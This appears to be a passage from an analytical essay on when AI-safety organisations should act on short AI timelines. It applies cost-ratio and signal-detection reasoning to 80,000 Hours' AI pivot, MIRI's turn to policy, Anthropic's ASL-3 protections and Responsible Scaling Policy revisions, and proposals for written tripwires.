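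The announcement is more specific about what the pivot would sacrifice. 80,000 Hours said that it would do little or no research on careers outside AI, that those areas would become more neglected, and that it was "taking a bet" that might not work out. It also set something like a separate threshold for each part of its work. Its job board would keep listing non-AI jobs that met a higher bar, because finding them takes little away from finding AI jobs. New articles on other topics would mostly stop, because they need the same writers as articles on AI.

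Some of the downsides of focusing on AI would arise even if timelines were short. One reader argued that if transformative AI is five years away, specialists in nuclear and biological risks need to be doing their best work now, whether or not they believe in short timelines. An 80,000 Hours staff member replied that a narrower focus might lose some of the organisation's traditional audience and so could even reduce its influence on AI. The staff member weighed this against the risk of failing to reach new audiences and missing big opportunities on the most pressing problem. The two raised both kinds of error, but neither estimated how much harm either error would do.

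The announcement mentions no threshold set in advance for the pivot. 80,000 Hours said it would have "a reasonably high threshold" for reversing it and planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong. A reader called untanglerfish asked for a firmer commitment, such as a promise to return to the broader focus if AI investment fell below a stated sum or models failed a named benchmark by 2030.

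A partial test came in 2026, when 80,000 Hours changed "by 2030" on its page to "within the next decade" but kept the same strategy. It explained that it now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, and gave neither period a probability above 50%. If the pivot pays off only when AGI arrives by 2030, 80,000 Hours is now acting as if k were above 1. If the work is just as useful for an arrival in 2034, the cutoff is later than 2030 and the footnote doesn't imply that k is above 1.

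An organisation can also be right to stay pivoted at a probability of short timelines too low to have justified the pivot. Suppose quick work is worth 5 units if timelines are short, slow work is worth 1 if they are long, and switching in either direction loses 0.5. An organisation doing slow work should then pivot when short timelines are more than 25% likely, and one doing quick work should switch back only when they are less than 8% likely. Between those figures, each should continue its current work. Staying pivoted is therefore weaker evidence about an organisation's k than a recent pivot.

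### MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000, spent most of the 2010s on technical research into aligning AI with human aims. In January 2024, MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. Its main policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans.

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives two reasons: the organisation had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and more hopeful that governments might agree to stop. The first reason depends partly on timelines, but MIRI wrote that it "already had short timelines" before 2023. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made some of its staff more pessimistic. The surprise MIRI describes at greatest length is how receptive the public and policymakers were to warnings about extinction.

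In an autumn 2023 poll, most of MIRI's researchers gave expected arrival times for AGI, with a median of 9 years and a mean of 14.6. MIRI had already expected AGI soon when research was still its main work. Its estimate of what each kind of work could achieve changed most, and that estimate belongs in the payoff matrix. Treating the median as a 50% chance of AGI by 2032 and inferring a k of at least 1 would therefore misread the decision. An actor can cross its threshold because the threshold has fallen, even if its probability of short timelines hasn't changed.

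The new work also fits the definition of a pivot only loosely, because an agreement to halt AI could be useful whether the danger was five years away or thirty. Research that needs decades did lose priority, though.

MIRI stated no threshold in advance, and the change was gradual. In 2020 it said that a research programme begun in 2017 had "largely failed", and it spent the next two years looking for better plans. Lisa Thiergart, a member of its staff, disagreed with the 2024 strategy. She thought research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term, and that in the next one to three years MIRI would achieve more by influencing AI laboratories than by hoping for substantial regulation.

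A reader questioned the evidence against research, estimating that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment. With so few attempts, failure was likely whether or not the problem was solvable, so the likelihood ratio of failure was close to 1. Another reader said that if alignment appeared to go well in the next few years, MIRI might lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings.

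### Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4

The AI company Anthropic did have a rule before it acted. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, required stronger protections for models with more dangerous capabilities. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached it needed a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which make the model harder to misuse or steal.

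Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the rule also applied if the company had not yet determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. That was the case for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic reported that the model did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related test tasks. In its announcement, reproduced by the Longterm Wiki, the company said that it had clearly ruled out the risk for every earlier model but could not do so for this one. It applied the protections without concluding that they were necessary.

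In signal detection terms, this is a lenient criterion, because weak evidence of danger is enough for a yes and the burden of proof falls on the claim that the model is safe. Anthropic published no probability, but suppose it kept the weaker protections only when it was at least 95% confident that a model was below the threshold. It would then strengthen them whenever the chance of a dangerous capability was above 5%, which implies a k of at least 19.

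Such a high ratio is easier to defend here than for a funder's pivot. Anthropic expected the protections to add only moderate computing costs and occasionally block harmless requests, and it could remove them if further tests were reassuring. Activating them early also gave its staff practice. Staff gain that practice even if the model isn't dangerous, so it reduces the extra loss from a false alarm and raises k.

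The drawback of a lenient rule is that when the tests are poor (d′ is low) and misses are the main concern, the best rule is nearly always to act, whatever the tests show. Anthropic (2026), for example, says its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests aren't good enough to show that it is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

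An alarm from such a rule also gives others little information. With a d′ of 1, an alarm under the first section's low criterion has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.35, compared with more than 4 under the high one. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but it found that its own uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action.

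### What the policy says now

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It gave three reasons: preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected, government action had been slow, and one company could hardly meet the highest levels of protection alone.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July, keeps the ASL-3 protections or stronger ones. But Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow if other companies do not. It also publishes risk reports on its models every three to six months.

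The original policy included a much more demanding promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Under version 3.4, if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, Anthropic will delay its own until it has a strong argument for safety. If competitors are close, its commitments are weaker, though it can still choose to pause.

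One threshold in the new policy is close to the funder's target. Anthropic will consider AI research automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. The policy measures the doubling against the fastest extended progress seen before AI contributed much to research. METR's estimate for October 2026 instead used the year before as its baseline, and its range of 1.3 to 3 times includes values above and below a doubling, so even a numerical threshold can leave room for dispute.

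In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than the company would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway.

### Why published decisions are weak evidence about k

Three decisions are too few to show what cost ratio people in AI safety generally use, and none of them provides a probability we can put directly into the formula. The sample is also biased, because an organisation that considers a pivot and decides against it rarely announces that. Its decision would give an upper limit on k, while decisions to pivot give only lower limits, so a collection of announcements will make k look higher than it is.

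An organisation may also have several reasons for a decision, some of them unpublished. 80,000 Hours appointed a new chief executive in January 2024 and separated from its parent charity, Effective Ventures, on 1 April 2025. Many of its staff already considered AI the top priority. Its change of strategy could owe as much to new leadership and independence as to new evidence about timelines, and we can't tell which from the public record. Anthropic's decision is easier to interpret because the company had already published its rule, though concern for its reputation during a product launch may also have influenced the decision.

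### Triggers written in advance

An organisation would remove some of this ambiguity by writing down its trigger before the evidence arrives. Holden Karnofsky argued for such triggers before he defended Anthropic's rewritten policy. His *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) supports commitments of the form "if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place", with a delay if necessary. He calls these capabilities tripwires.

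He would reserve tripwires for risks that could do many billions of dollars of damage and need protections that are expensive or slow to prepare. If a protection is quick and cheap, a company should adopt it as soon as the risk is even somewhat plausible. Each tripwire should also have a corresponding "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that is practical to run. For a weapons tripwire, a model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. If it succeeds, the company should assume that the dangerous capability may well be present. Failing an easier test is reassuring if a model must be able to pass that test to pass the hard one.

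Karnofsky admits that nobody has done the full analysis of costs and benefits that good tripwires require. He argues that companies shouldn't wait for it, because they aren't waiting for it before they build more powerful systems.

Sarma and colleagues are more sceptical. They point out that AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered benchmarks designed to last for years, and that no single milestone changed policy dramatically. In their view, thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their significance once they are reached, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. They would use indicators to structure regular assessments, not to trigger automatic responses. The triggers they recommend, such as AI substantially automating more than half of AI research, would only prompt planners to reassess their assumptions.

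The history of those milestones is weak evidence against tripwires, because governments had not committed to do anything when AI passed an examination. They may also have been right to do nothing, if the milestones were about as likely under long timelines as under short ones. Anthropic had made a commitment and acted on it, but its experience since then supports the point that thresholds are hard to specify.

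Karnofsky has moved in that direction himself. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a 2026 post giving his personal views, he expects some people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments" and notes that Anthropic could always revise its policy. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that Karnofsky now considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. A commenter on Karnofsky's post objected that he had once written a whole report in favour of if-then commitments.

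The pattern at Anthropic suggests that a commitment is more likely to last when the company can afford to act on it. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections, which it had found it could run at reasonable cost, and weakened the promise to pause. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, expects companies to resist written triggers because they limit managers' discretion. False alarms then damage the triggers' credibility and create pressure to relax them. He proposes a public registry where companies and governments would file dated plans stating their thresholds, actions and resources. A company might have to post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. The bond would make a miss more expensive and so raise the company's k.

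A trigger is worth writing only if the result could change the funder's decision. In the earlier example, an adviser's 20% rises to 30% if an AI agent finishes a month-long software project by June 2028 and falls to 10% if it doesn't. With a k of 5, the threshold of 17% is between the two, so the funder can commit now to pivot if the agent succeeds and stay put if it fails. Waiting until June 2028 would still leave six months before the last useful start date for three-year work. With a k of 10, the threshold is 9% and the funder should pivot either way, so waiting would only waste time.

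Undoing a pivot requires stronger evidence. With the switching costs used above, a funder that has already pivoted should go back only if its probability of short timelines falls below 8%. A funder starting at 20% would need evidence almost three times as likely under long timelines as under short ones. An unfinished software project would not be enough, so the funder would need a stronger sign, or a second sign that added new information.
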